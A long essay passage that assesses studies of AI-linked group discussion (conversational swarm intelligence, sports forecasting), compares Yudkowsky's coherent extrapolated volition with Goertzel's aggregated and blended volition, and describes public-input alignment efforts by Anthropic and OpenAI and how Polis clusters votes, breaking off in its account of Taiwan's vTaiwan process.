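In the first test of accuracy, described in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs and gave them ten possible answers for how many it held. The participants had up to four minutes to answer alone in a survey, and four minutes to discuss the question in 47 linked rooms. The average individual was off by 55 per cent, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) by 42 per cent, the survey mean by 25 per cent, and the linked rooms by 12 per cent.

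That result comes from one jar. Even if the linked rooms were generally no more accurate than the survey mean, they would come closer on about half of all jars. The paper's reported significance test compares the rooms with the average individual, whom the survey mean also beat. The rooms had about half the survey mean's error, but Navajas and colleagues found a similar improvement by averaging the answers of four separate discussion groups, with no AI involved. Talking in small groups, rather than the agents, may therefore explain the result.

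In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) used many more questions. They gave groups of about 35 people Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern from eight options. Each group split into seven linked rooms and had four minutes per question. On one question, a wrong answer led at first. The right answer overtook it after 62 seconds, fell back, and then pulled ahead for good after 106 seconds.

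The groups got 80.5 per cent right, compared with 45.7 per cent for the average of 35 people who took the test alone. The researchers converted scores to IQ with this formula, in which 18.6 is the standard deviation of the individual scores:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − 45.7) / 18.6

A score of 80.5 converts to 128 on a scale where 100 is the average of those 35 paid participants. The scale therefore compares the groups with them rather than with the general population.

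To find out whether the agents had helped, the researchers also simulated a vote. They sorted individual tests into imaginary rooms, took the most popular answer in each room, and then took the most popular answer across rooms. The simulated vote scored 64.1 per cent, equivalent to an IQ of 115. But the simulation included no discussion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agents from that of ordinary discussion.

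Discussion alone could help a lot on such puzzles, because someone who sees the pattern can usually explain it. On the harder half of the test, individuals got 29.5 per cent of questions right and the linked groups got 70.1 per cent. If those questions were all equally hard, at least one person in a room of five would have the right answer about 83 per cent of the time, though the figure would be lower if difficulty varied. A fair test of the agents would need a comparison with rooms where people talk without them.

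*Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people invented products instead of finding a correct answer. Two groups of about 75 had 12 minutes to think of new uses for traffic cones, then 12 minutes for toilet plungers. One group started in a single large chat room and then used linked rooms of five, and the other did the reverse. In 147 surveys, 75 per cent of participants preferred the linked rooms overall, and over 80 per cent felt more heard in them.

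The study did not compare the number or quality of the ideas, which matters most for a system meant to synthesise new ones. Even without AI, people would probably feel more heard in a group of five than in a group of 75.

*Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023) reports an earlier test in which 81 voters from one American political party converged on a preferred candidate within six minutes. The result is useful evidence that a group can agree quickly, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because there is no correct answer to compare the voters' choice with.

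### Forecasting games

Sports forecasts offer a better test, because there are many questions and nobody knows the answers in advance. In the 2026 basketball study, groups of 25 to 30 paid fans discussed 56 games for about five minutes each. They predicted which team would beat the spread, the points handicap that bookmakers set to make the two sides roughly equal bets. Six forecasts were toss-ups. The groups got 31 of the other 50 right, or 62 per cent. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.

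Unanimous AI (2026) announced in a press release that the groups had beaten both the betting odds and Polymarket, a prediction market that scored 55 per cent. The paper's evidence that they beat Polymarket is weaker than the announcement suggests. Its statistical test uses a score of 68 per cent for the groups, which leaves out the 12 games with the least conversation, and the result still misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062). The market's exact score of 54.8 per cent is also odd, because no whole number of correct picks out of 50 gives that percentage.

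The headline figure in the earlier baseball study, *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also covers only some of the games. Groups of 20 to 25 fans predicted the winners of 59 games. When they predicted a win by at least 1.5 runs, they were right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers called these high-confidence predictions. The groups were right on only 41 per cent of the other games.

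| Study | All scored games | Expected from the odds | Selected games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, 2026 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 50% | 26 of 38 (68%), with more conversation |
| Baseball, 2025 | 34 of 59 (58%) | about 55% | 21 of 27 (78%), high confidence |

A group that knows when it is right would be valuable, so the baseball study is worth repeating, with the rule for what counts as high confidence set in advance. But across all 59 games, the groups did only slightly better than the odds. Livelier discussion went with better high-confidence picks but worse low-confidence ones.

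Rosenberg's stated goal is a group that outperforms every member, human or AI. In the basketball study, the groups did better than 36 of the 43 people who had made at least 12 forecasts. The other seven did at least as well as the groups, perhaps partly by luck. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reports that groups picking fantasy football players beat 66 per cent of the people who picked by survey.

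The basketball researchers also collected everyone's predictions before the discussion. They compared the groups with these people individually but not with the majority of their individual predictions, so the results don't show whether talking improved on a vote.

People from the company that sells the method wrote or co-wrote all of these studies, so none is an independent replication. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote several, including the IQ, brainstorming and basketball studies, so those had some outside scrutiny.

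### People against AI alone

Of these experiments, only the jar test compared the groups with an AI working alone, and that AI, GPT-4, is now several generations old. GPT-4 also made a simple mistake. It assumed a jar 15 centimetres wide and 25 high and gave the volume as 1,767 cubic centimetres, but a jar of that size holds about 4,418.

With the right volume, the same method gives about 1,055 gumballs before allowing for the gaps between them. GPT-4's small allowance for gaps would reduce that to about 950, which is too high by roughly as much as its original answer was too low, since the true number is about 659. But randomly packed balls fill only about 64 per cent of a container, and using that figure gives 675, an error of less than 3 per cent. The dimensions were guesses, so the close match is partly luck. Still, correcting one multiplication and one assumption would move GPT-4 from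 third to first, so its place in the ranking can't mean much.

In a newer study, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) added AI agents to group discussions. The agents searched the internet and told the group relevant facts, such as a pitcher's recent form. Rooms of four or five fans discussed 34 baseball games, half the time with an agent. They picked the winner 76.4 per cent of the time with an agent and 60 per cent without one (p = 0.050). The agents made no reliable difference to forecasts of total runs.

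The researchers suggest that agents help only when people already have some skill at the task. But they did not ask the agent to make its own forecasts from the facts it found. If the agent could have reached 76 per cent alone, the people would have added nothing.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the EA Forum, reports contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting programs. In the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the AI team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where a negative score means it did worse than the professionals. The second result could be due to chance, but the other three are less likely to be. The review also says that the professionals still ranked above individual programs on a current leaderboard. It is cautious about papers claiming that AI has caught up, because they test models on questions whose outcomes are already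 known, and the models may have had access to the answers.

Some teams of professionals forecast better than the AI systems of mid-2025, but this is weak evidence about whether randomly chosen fans in linked rooms would beat a current model. The rooms could also contain language models instead of people. In the jar experiment by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, groups of different language models also became more accurate by talking. A proper comparison would test linked people against linked models, and a mixed group against both.

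### Generative collective intelligence

Kehler, Page and colleagues (2025) set out a broader plan in *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence*. AI would both take part in a discussion and organise the knowledge that comes out of it. People would set the goals and supply judgment and experience, while the AI would decide which ideas to show to whom and record where each idea came from.

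The plan ranks ideas through comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a score. In the paper's example, ten people compare three handles for a spatula. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and eight prefer B to C. The method looks for values a, b and c that best fit these choices, using the rule:

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

The best fit is about 0.47 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.17 for C, close to the rounded figures in the paper. These values imply that about 73 per cent of people would choose A over C. Only 60 per cent did, because the method can't match inconsistent choices exactly. The method uses the same formula as reward models, written with values instead of scores, so it also ignores how strongly people feel.

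The second principle is minimum regret. Regret is the difference between the result someone got and the best result available, and the aim is to keep the worst possible regret small. People therefore copy what works for others but keep trying some unfamiliar options. The paper compares this to bees, most of which ignore the first scout that returns excited about a new flower bed. A few go and look, and if they come back excited too, the rest follow. A system built this way would show people some untested ideas as well as the current favourites. It would also hide who proposed each idea, so that people judged the idea and not its author's status.

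One of the paper's cases resembles the loop. A project on the future of biotechnology brought together drug companies, insurers, investors and patient groups. The system ranked their points by shared importance. Participants reviewed the ranking on video calls and often returned with new ideas. One result was a proposal to treat healthcare as an asset class instead of an expense, which the paper calls a potential breakthrough.

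That claim is hard to judge because the details are private, there was no comparison group, and the paper does not show that anyone has made the idea work. Kehler is also chief scientist at CrowdSmart, whose technology the paper's examples use. The paper explains how such a system might be organised, but gives little evidence that it would outperform a good committee.

### Could people keep up?

Rosenberg hopes that people could eventually talk to the group itself. Later participants would talk with agents that represent earlier discussions, until one person could question or argue with a single "Pluribus" agent that represents everyone who took part before them. He argues on moral grounds that managers will otherwise hand important decisions to AI once it seems cleverer than their staff, and that a group of people and AI agents would keep human values in the process. He also warns that people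 may trust an agent too readily, or that someone may use one to manipulate them. His agents therefore label which room a point came from and do not act as moderators.

Goertzel is less confident that people could remain central. He and Joel Pitt favour linking advanced AI closely to the global brain, but they expect self-improving AI to eventually far surpass any system in which humans play a significant part.

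In the basketball study, participants typed between 38 and 56 characters a minute on average, depending on the game. In five minutes, a group of 25 to 30 people produced roughly a thousand words, which a language model can read in seconds. Connecting more rooms would add words, but each person would still read and reply at the same speed. As the AI improved, waiting for people to discuss each step would slow it down more and more.

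That argument applies mainly to reasoning. People could still tell the AI what they had seen and what they wanted, but if it no longer needed their help to work out the plan, they would be supplying it with information rather than forming part of the superintelligence.

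## The case for a machine that works out what humanity wants

If people end up only supplying a superintelligence with information, the machine still needs a way to decide what it should do based on what they say. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that it should work out what humanity wants without taking anyone's stated wishes at face value. He left aside the problem of making the machine stick to any aim at all, which he considered harder.

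### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. To find Fred's volition, a helper has to imagine a Fred who knows more, which Yudkowsky calls extrapolating.

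Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would model the minds of everyone alive, in as much detail as it needed, and estimate what they would want if they were changed in four ways.

- They know more. Fred would ask for box B.
- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would find a simpler one after another week's thought.
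- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count it as part of his volition.
- They have grown up further together. The AI would model people influencing one another, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

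The further the AI extrapolates, the less reason there is to trust the result. Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of this problem. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but a version of him from the far future might want things that today's Fred could not understand. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, such as when someone wants a banana only when he doesn't have one.

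### Why only shared wishes count

People's extrapolated wishes would still conflict in places, and the AI would act only where they cohere. Unlike in a majority vote, strong and settled wishes would count for more than weak or confused ones. In Yudkowsky's example, a clear and strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a muddled, minor one held by 60 per cent.

The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He changed his mind about this rule while writing the essay. He decided it suited a society that people might choose to live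 in, but worried that building it into the AI from the start could make the programmers' first mistakes too hard to undo.

When people's wishes on a question don't cohere, humanity as a whole has no shared wish, and any answer the AI gave would come from its programmers. Yudkowsky therefore forbids the programmers to force an answer. The AI should leave the question open, and if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should shut down safely.

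He also saw CEV as a beginning. Humanity's extrapolated wishes would determine what came next, perhaps a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI. In the meantime, he hoped it would provide something like emergency first aid, with a few background rules that people could learn and understand, without managing individual lives.

### Why not ask people what they want now?

Yudkowsky objects to a direct vote because people's decisions don't match their volitions, as in Fred's case. He expects people to take over by voting directly once they are wise enough for the two to match.

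His second reason is that moral views change. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Some would have been appalled that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A powerful machine that carried out the wishes of people in 1800 might have made those attitudes permanent, and people today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as bad.

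Programmers who wrote their own moral principles into the machine would have the same problem, and would also leave out most of what people care about. An AI ordered to protect people from harm, for example, might take away their liberty to do it. Yudkowsky says he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence, and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake, not to trust their present selves and to include everyone in the world. He thinks he should follow the same advice. John (2025) adds the practical worry that if many people try to align AI to their own values, they will race to finish first and destroy a great deal of value in the process.

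In the airport case, even without a letter from the two mechanics, CEV could have rejected homes on the apron if the AI had found out about the fuel. It would have worked out that residents who liked the plan would have opposed it if they had known. But CEV has no return step. Yudkowsky guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they need to develop their own philosophy. He also gives it no moral authority, so people would have no duty to agree with it.

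The main human check he discusses is a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He is not sure the final design would need one. A Last Judge could have rejected the whole airport plan, but couldn't have told the AI to move the homes to the car parks.

### Summarising people as they are

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel liked the spirit of CEV but not the extrapolation. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he retells the story of Fred and Steve with a wedding in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie. The AI looks into his mind, finds that she reminds him of his mother, and works out that a more self-aware Fred would be disgusted by the match. By the same reasoning as in the original story, it concludes that Fred doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel would be very wary of any being that treated him this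 way, and he thinks finding out such things for himself is part of being Fred.

His alternative, coherent aggregated volition or CAV, uses "volition" in the ordinary sense of what a person chooses. It considers people's goals and beliefs together, because what someone means by a goal often depends on what they believe. The AI would then look for one set of goals and beliefs that does as well as possible on four criteria:

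- it is logically consistent;
- it is compact, meaning that it takes little space to state;
- it is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold;
- evidence supports its beliefs.

These criteria can conflict. A list of everything everybody wants would closely resemble people's views, but would be enormous and full of contradictions. "Be kind" is short and consistent but settles very little. Somebody has to decide how much each criterion matters, how to measure evidence and which kind of average to use. Goertzel regards this freedom as an advantage and suspects that CEV would need similar choices if anyone specified it as precisely. Changing one setting might change the AI's conclusion about whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

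CAV is easier to test than CEV. Goertzel suggests trying it on simple programs whose goals and beliefs are written out in logic. He thought it might become possible to use CAV on real populations once machines could scan people's brains without surgery. Tim Tyler, commenting on the post, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before the scanners. Long interviews with an AI are now another way to collect people's goals and beliefs, though they record only what people are able and willing to say.

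Goertzel admits that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He considers one remedy, using the views people hold in a reflective mood and leaving out what they want in a rage. That would help with Fred's plan to kill Steve if it were a passing impulse, but not with a prejudice Fred holds calmly.

### Blending instead of averaging

The word "aggregated" led readers to think that Goertzel wanted to average people's opinions. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, therefore renamed the idea coherent blended volition, or CBV. They took the notion of a conceptual blend from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's work on creativity. A blend combines selected parts of existing ideas into a new one with its own character. A houseboat, for example, has the kitchen and bedroom of a house and the hull of a boat, but no foundations.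 The college in the airport plan is a blend of this kind.

Even an ingenious blend of values counts only if the people whose views went into it also agree that it contains enough of what matters to them.

Goertzel and Pitt base their approach to reaching such a blend on the method in Adam Kahane and Peter Senge's book *Solving Tough Problems*, which they credit with helping to end apartheid peacefully. People with deeply opposed views explore possible futures together in detail. As they get to know one another and work through concrete situations, they hold their abstract positions less rigidly and may find combinations that nobody with a single point of view would have reached. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, later used the term CBV for public deliberation there.

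Goertzel and Pitt worried that the internet of 2012 encouraged short exchanges between like-minded people. People could easily find others who shared their interests, search engines showed them what they already liked, and Twitter limited messages to 140 characters. Goertzel and Pitt wanted tools for long exchanges between people who would not normally meet, soon enough that the results could shape the goals of the first powerful AI systems.

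### One forest, three plans

Suppose a town has to decide what to do with its forest over the next twenty years, and its residents form three groups of equal size. Sawmill workers want to log 80 per cent of the forest. Naturalists want no logging, because they love the old trees at the centre. People who live along the edge fear wildfire and want to clear the 10 per cent nearest their houses.

The ordinary average of the three wishes is to cut 30 per cent. But there are other averages. One way to find a compromise x is to make this sum as small as possible:

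|x − 0|^p + |x − 10|^p + |x − 80|^p

A larger p gives more weight to whoever is furthest from getting their wish. With p = 1, the answer is 10 per cent, which is the median. With p = 2, it is 30 per cent, and as p grows it approaches 40 per cent, halfway between the extremes. Goertzel lists a choice of this kind among CAV's settings, though CAV would also compare people's reasons and beliefs. Given only a percentage, the town would still have to decide where to cut. It could log 30 per cent by felling the old trees, which would leave the edge as dangerous as before and the mill short of wood.

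An AI that extrapolates would start with what people don't know. Suppose the town has put out every fire for a century, so the forest has filled with young trees, and the next big fire will kill the old ones too. The naturalists have heard this and don't believe it. The AI is certain of it, and predicts that if the naturalists were convinced, they would want the young trees thinned, even at the centre. The mill workers and householders would also want this, since a fire would destroy timber and homes. Because all three groups' wishes cohere, the AI has the whole forest thinned. The groups would still disagree about whether the forest is mainly for timber or for wildlife, so the AI leaves that question open.

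To reach a blend, the groups meet over a map and discuss what would happen in a dry summer. They agree to thin a wide belt between the houses and the old trees. The mill buys the thin trunks and changes its machinery to glue small pieces into beams, an idea nobody had suggested before the meeting. They leave the centre uncut because the naturalists would reject any plan that allowed cutting there. All three groups approve, but the centre is still full of young trees and could burn.

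The blend therefore keeps a factual mistake that extrapolation removes, but the extrapolated plan would cut trees where the naturalists most object to it. To justify this, the AI would have to be right about the fire and also right that the naturalists, once convinced, would choose thinning. Some of them might prefer to let the forest burn and grow back without human interference.

### An AI that runs the panel

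Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to do the blending, with help from AI. They suggested, among other things, that an advanced AI could facilitate the Delphi method, in which an anonymous panel answers questions, reads a summary of the answers and answers again. The AI would summarise the panel's views and identify conflicts for the next round. They assume it would be vastly intelligent and could therefore handle far more participants than a human facilitator. It could also choose people whose views were known to differ.

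This is an early statement of the loop, though with a chosen panel instead of a whole population. Choosing people who disagree makes sense when the aim is to blend views, for the same reason that extra people with the same errors add little to a crowd's accuracy. But it would distort a vote, because a view held by one resident in a hundred might get as many seats on the panel as a view held by half the town.

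Goertzel and Pitt also imagine a kind of direct democracy for people who have no time to study every policy. The AI would make decisions from a profile of each citizen's beliefs, and citizens could step in on contentious issues. When a dispute arose, the AI would bring the opposing sides together to discuss it in more depth. The profiles could be wrong, as simulated participants can be, and citizens would have to notice a mistake before they could correct it.

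The proposal is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain how panellists would check the AI's summary. They would depend on the AI even more than experts depend on a human facilitator, because nobody could read a million submissions to see what it had left out.

### Should people or a machine do the combining?

Goertzel and Pitt think people would probably define their collective values better by working together than by delegating the job to a machine. They point out that there are many ways to program CEV, and that choosing between them would take a series of subtle human judgments. They also expected tools for serious discussion to be easier to build in the near future than software that extrapolates anyone's wishes. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models cannot serve some democratic functions even in principle.

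Yudkowsky accepts that programmers' choices would make a huge difference, but thinks this is unavoidable, because somebody still has to decide to hand the question to humanity. The designers of a discussion forum also choose who speaks and what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky believes CEV has the advantage that it could correct a bad start, since it would replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes called for something else. That safeguard works only if the first version extrapolates well enough to detect its own faults.

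Yudkowsky also agrees with much of Goertzel's complaint about the wedding, as long as the helper is human. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend or a politician should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives. He applies a different standard to a machine with the power of a genie. He sees little moral difference between the machine shooting Fred and it granting a wish that it has warned him is deadly. This argument is persuasive when Fred is about to die through ignorance, but much less so when he is about to marry Susie.

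The two sides are closer than they first appear, because an AI that writes the summaries, picks out the conflicts and selects the panel already does much of the combining of people's views. The main difference is that people can reject the result under CBV, whereas under CEV the machine's prediction of their considered view can override what they say.

### Would people's wishes converge?

Goertzel and Pitt see no strong reason to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree or, if they did, to reflect human needs in a way that people could understand. Equally intelligent people can differ greatly in their ethics, partly because they had different experiences in a different order. Goertzel had seen something similar in experiments with a reasoning program. When he gave the program inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time, it sometimes ended up with beliefs very different from the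 original ones, even though there was a consistent set close to the originals. He concedes that this isn't the same as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but it suggests that a series of sensible corrections can take a person's views a long way from where they started.

Yudkowsky replies that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and that extrapolation would reduce all of these. He also thinks kindness adds up across people while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This is a reason for hope, though two people who love everyone can still disagree about abortion or who should own the land.

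CEV also doesn't assume that wishes will converge. Yudkowsky allows that humanity may want nothing in particular, and he would let programmers try a few other reasonable definitions of "want" before giving up. This answers the objection logically, but it could leave the builders of a superintelligence with no goal to give it.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects to the search for one true set of values that most people supposedly share. He argues that people who talk this way often think they are defending democracy while they exclude radically different views from the debate. This objection applies less to CEV than to a list of official values, because CEV leaves real disagreements open. But its programmers would influence which disagreements count as real and which as mistakes, and the naturalists might suspect that the AI had misclassified theirs.

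### When somebody refuses every blend

Goertzel and Pitt state their approval condition in two ways. In one place, the parties must agree "to some extent" that the blend includes enough of their views. In another, everybody has to agree. A summary on the online forum LessWrong adopts the strict reading, under which every person must accept the blend.

Three groups in a town might all accept a blend of their views, but humanity could not. If each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of accepting a blend, independently of everyone else, the chance that a thousand people all accept is about 37 per cent. For ten thousand people, it is about one in 22,000. Requiring everyone to accept also rewards stubbornness, because the last person to hold out can demand almost anything.

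Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that people sometimes have to agree to disagree, and they hope that a well-run discussion will at least show where their values differ. But their discussion of blending gives no rule for what to do next. If nothing happens until everyone agrees, whoever prefers things as they are wins by default, which in the forest example would be the naturalists. The looser reading avoids deadlock, but somebody then has to decide how many refusals should block a proposal.

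Under CEV, nobody has a personal veto. Yudkowsky accepts that if the extrapolated wishes of 80 per cent of people agreed, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. A questioner asked why he wouldn't rule this out with a list of inalienable rights. He answered that writing the list himself would amount to taking over the world, and if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expects humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce a better bill of rights, and would rely on the Last Judge if they didn't.

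He also considers giving everyone their own wish separately, so that nobody is outvoted. He objects that programmers would first have to define who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and no one could change those rules later. A collective system could decide to become an individual one, but he thinks the reverse would be impossible. For someone in the 20 per cent, this argument favours starting with a collective system only if they have a good chance of surviving the first vote.

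### Putting public views into today's models

Nobody can carry out CEV, but AI companies have tried simpler ways of bringing public values into their systems. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, presented *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) as a step towards CEV. He noted that systems like ChatGPT already face questions of value, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion, and may later help decide which drugs are safe to approve. He suggested recording small groups of citizens as they deliberated on such questions and training a language model on the results. The model could then simulate deliberation on new questions, far more often than real groups could meet. He offered this as a personal idea that people could build in the medium term, not as a company plan.

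Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals using Polis, an online platform for large discussions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports separate pilot experiments in which Claude helped to run Polis discussions.

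They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic chose one of the public's principles, about respecting disability rights, to include in Claude 3, which it released in March 2024.

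OpenAI worked from people's reactions to examples. Its Model Spec is a document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller experiment that August. In this experiment, about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and twenty requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking.

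OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent match is hard to interpret as support for the Model Spec, because the model's training already included data about human preferences. Its rankings might have matched people's fairly often whatever the Model Spec contained, and OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

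OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a language model proposed new wording and kept whatever increased agreement with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could infer things that the automated method missed, for example that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a million people's responses that closely.

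OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidelines on generating political content. OpenAI deferred or rejected other proposals, partly because of risks that people judging single answers had no reason to consider, such as political persuasion aimed at individuals on a huge scale. That may have been sensible, but the participants could not hear the argument and respond. OpenAI did not show them its final proposals, and it accepts that these may not match what they meant.

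## The case for AI that maps public opinion and shows it back

Some designers, unlike OpenAI, want software to show a public its own opinions while the discussion is still going on, and to leave people to write the conclusions. The best-known tool is Polis, which dates from 2012 and has hosted thousands of conversations. Small and colleagues, who include its developers, call it a platform for "collective self-representation". Its most famous user is Taiwan, where Audrey Tang and volunteers used it in 2015 to find out what people wanted to do about Uber.

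### Listening to everyone at once

*'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) starts with the problem of how long it would take to hear everyone. A meeting where a million people each spoke for five minutes would last about 28 years at eight hours a day. Polls avoid this by asking everyone the same fixed questions, but this lets whoever writes the questions decide what the public can say.

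Ovadya's alternative is a collective response system. Participants may answer an open question in their own words, and everyone judges some of the other answers. The system then works out which answers best represent the group and shows them to the participants. Nobody has to read every answer, because the system can estimate how people would have judged the ones they didn't see. When the same people then respond to the results, Ovadya calls the process a collective dialogue. For example, a city might ask residents to name the biggest problem in its schools, then ask how to solve the one they chose. This is close to the loop, except that people can write all the text.

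Ovadya argues that the people closest to a problem, like the two mechanics at the airport, often know something that could help solve it but have no way to tell everyone else. He also argues that politics and social media reward people for stirring up conflict, whereas a collective response system can reward statements that both sides accept.

The approach also keeps aggregation's advantage over a machine-written plan, because anyone with the voting data can recount the support for a statement. Tang also hoped it would change how officials see the public. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* reports that Tang thinks senior civil servants need to see that online commenters are "not protesters or mobs, but actually people with distinct expertise".

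### How Polis works

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The software analyses votes on statements, not their wording, so it worked in Chinese without changes.

1. An organiser posts a question and usually adds some statements to start the discussion.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it harder to pick a fight or change the subject.
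3. The software puts the votes in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
4. It turns the matrix into a flat map by principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining differences. People who vote alike end up close together.
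5. It divides the people on the map into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the division with the tightest and best-separated groups.
6. It gives each statement a score for support across all the groups. Organisers can let participants see the map and the leading statements as the voting goes on.

Filling gaps with averages pulls people who voted on only a few statements towards the middle of the map. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements / statements the person voted on). Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. The method normally leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

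Suppose nine residents vote on three statements about the closed airport, and everyone votes on all three.

| Residents | A: build homes | B: leave it all open | C: never sell the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 people | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 people | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 person | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Everyone who agrees with A disagrees with B, so those two columns hold the same information and become a single axis. Two thirds of each side agree with C, so opinions on C don't depend on opinions about homes, and C becomes the second axis. After the software subtracts each column's average, the six people who want homes are at 0.94 on the first axis and the three who want open land are at −1.89. On the second axis, opponents of a sale are at 0.67 and the others are at −1.33. The first axis accounts for two thirds of the variation, and dividing the residents into two groups separates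 the six who want homes from the three who want open land.

For each group, the software then estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

P(agree) = (1 + number in the group who agree) / (2 + number in the group who voted)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the score, which the developers call group-aware consensus.

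| Statement | Agree in total | Homes group | Open-land group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build homes | 6 of 9 | 7/8 | 1/5 | 0.175 |
| B: leave it all open | 3 of 9 | 1/8 | 4/5 | 0.100 |
| C: never sell the land | 6 of 9 | 5/8 | 3/5 | 0.375 |

A and C would tie in an ordinary vote, but C's score is more than twice as high. A large group can't push a statement to the top if a small group rejects it. The developers intend this to protect against the tyranny of the majority. The drawback is that three people have as much influence on the score as six.

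A statement can win wide approval without being useful. Nearly everyone would agree that the city should spend its money wisely, but the council would learn nothing from that. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a search for common ground should also consider how much an issue matters to the discussion, because some widely approved statements are less relevant.

### Taiwan and Uber

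UberX let drivers without professional licences carry paying passengers, and taxi drivers were furious. Taiwan already had a process for discussing internet laws, called vTaiwan, which Hsiao, Lin and colleagues date to 2014 in *vTaiwan*. The government had set it up with g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, after the Sunflower Movement protests. But Tang has said the existing process didn't work for Uber, because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on a working group.

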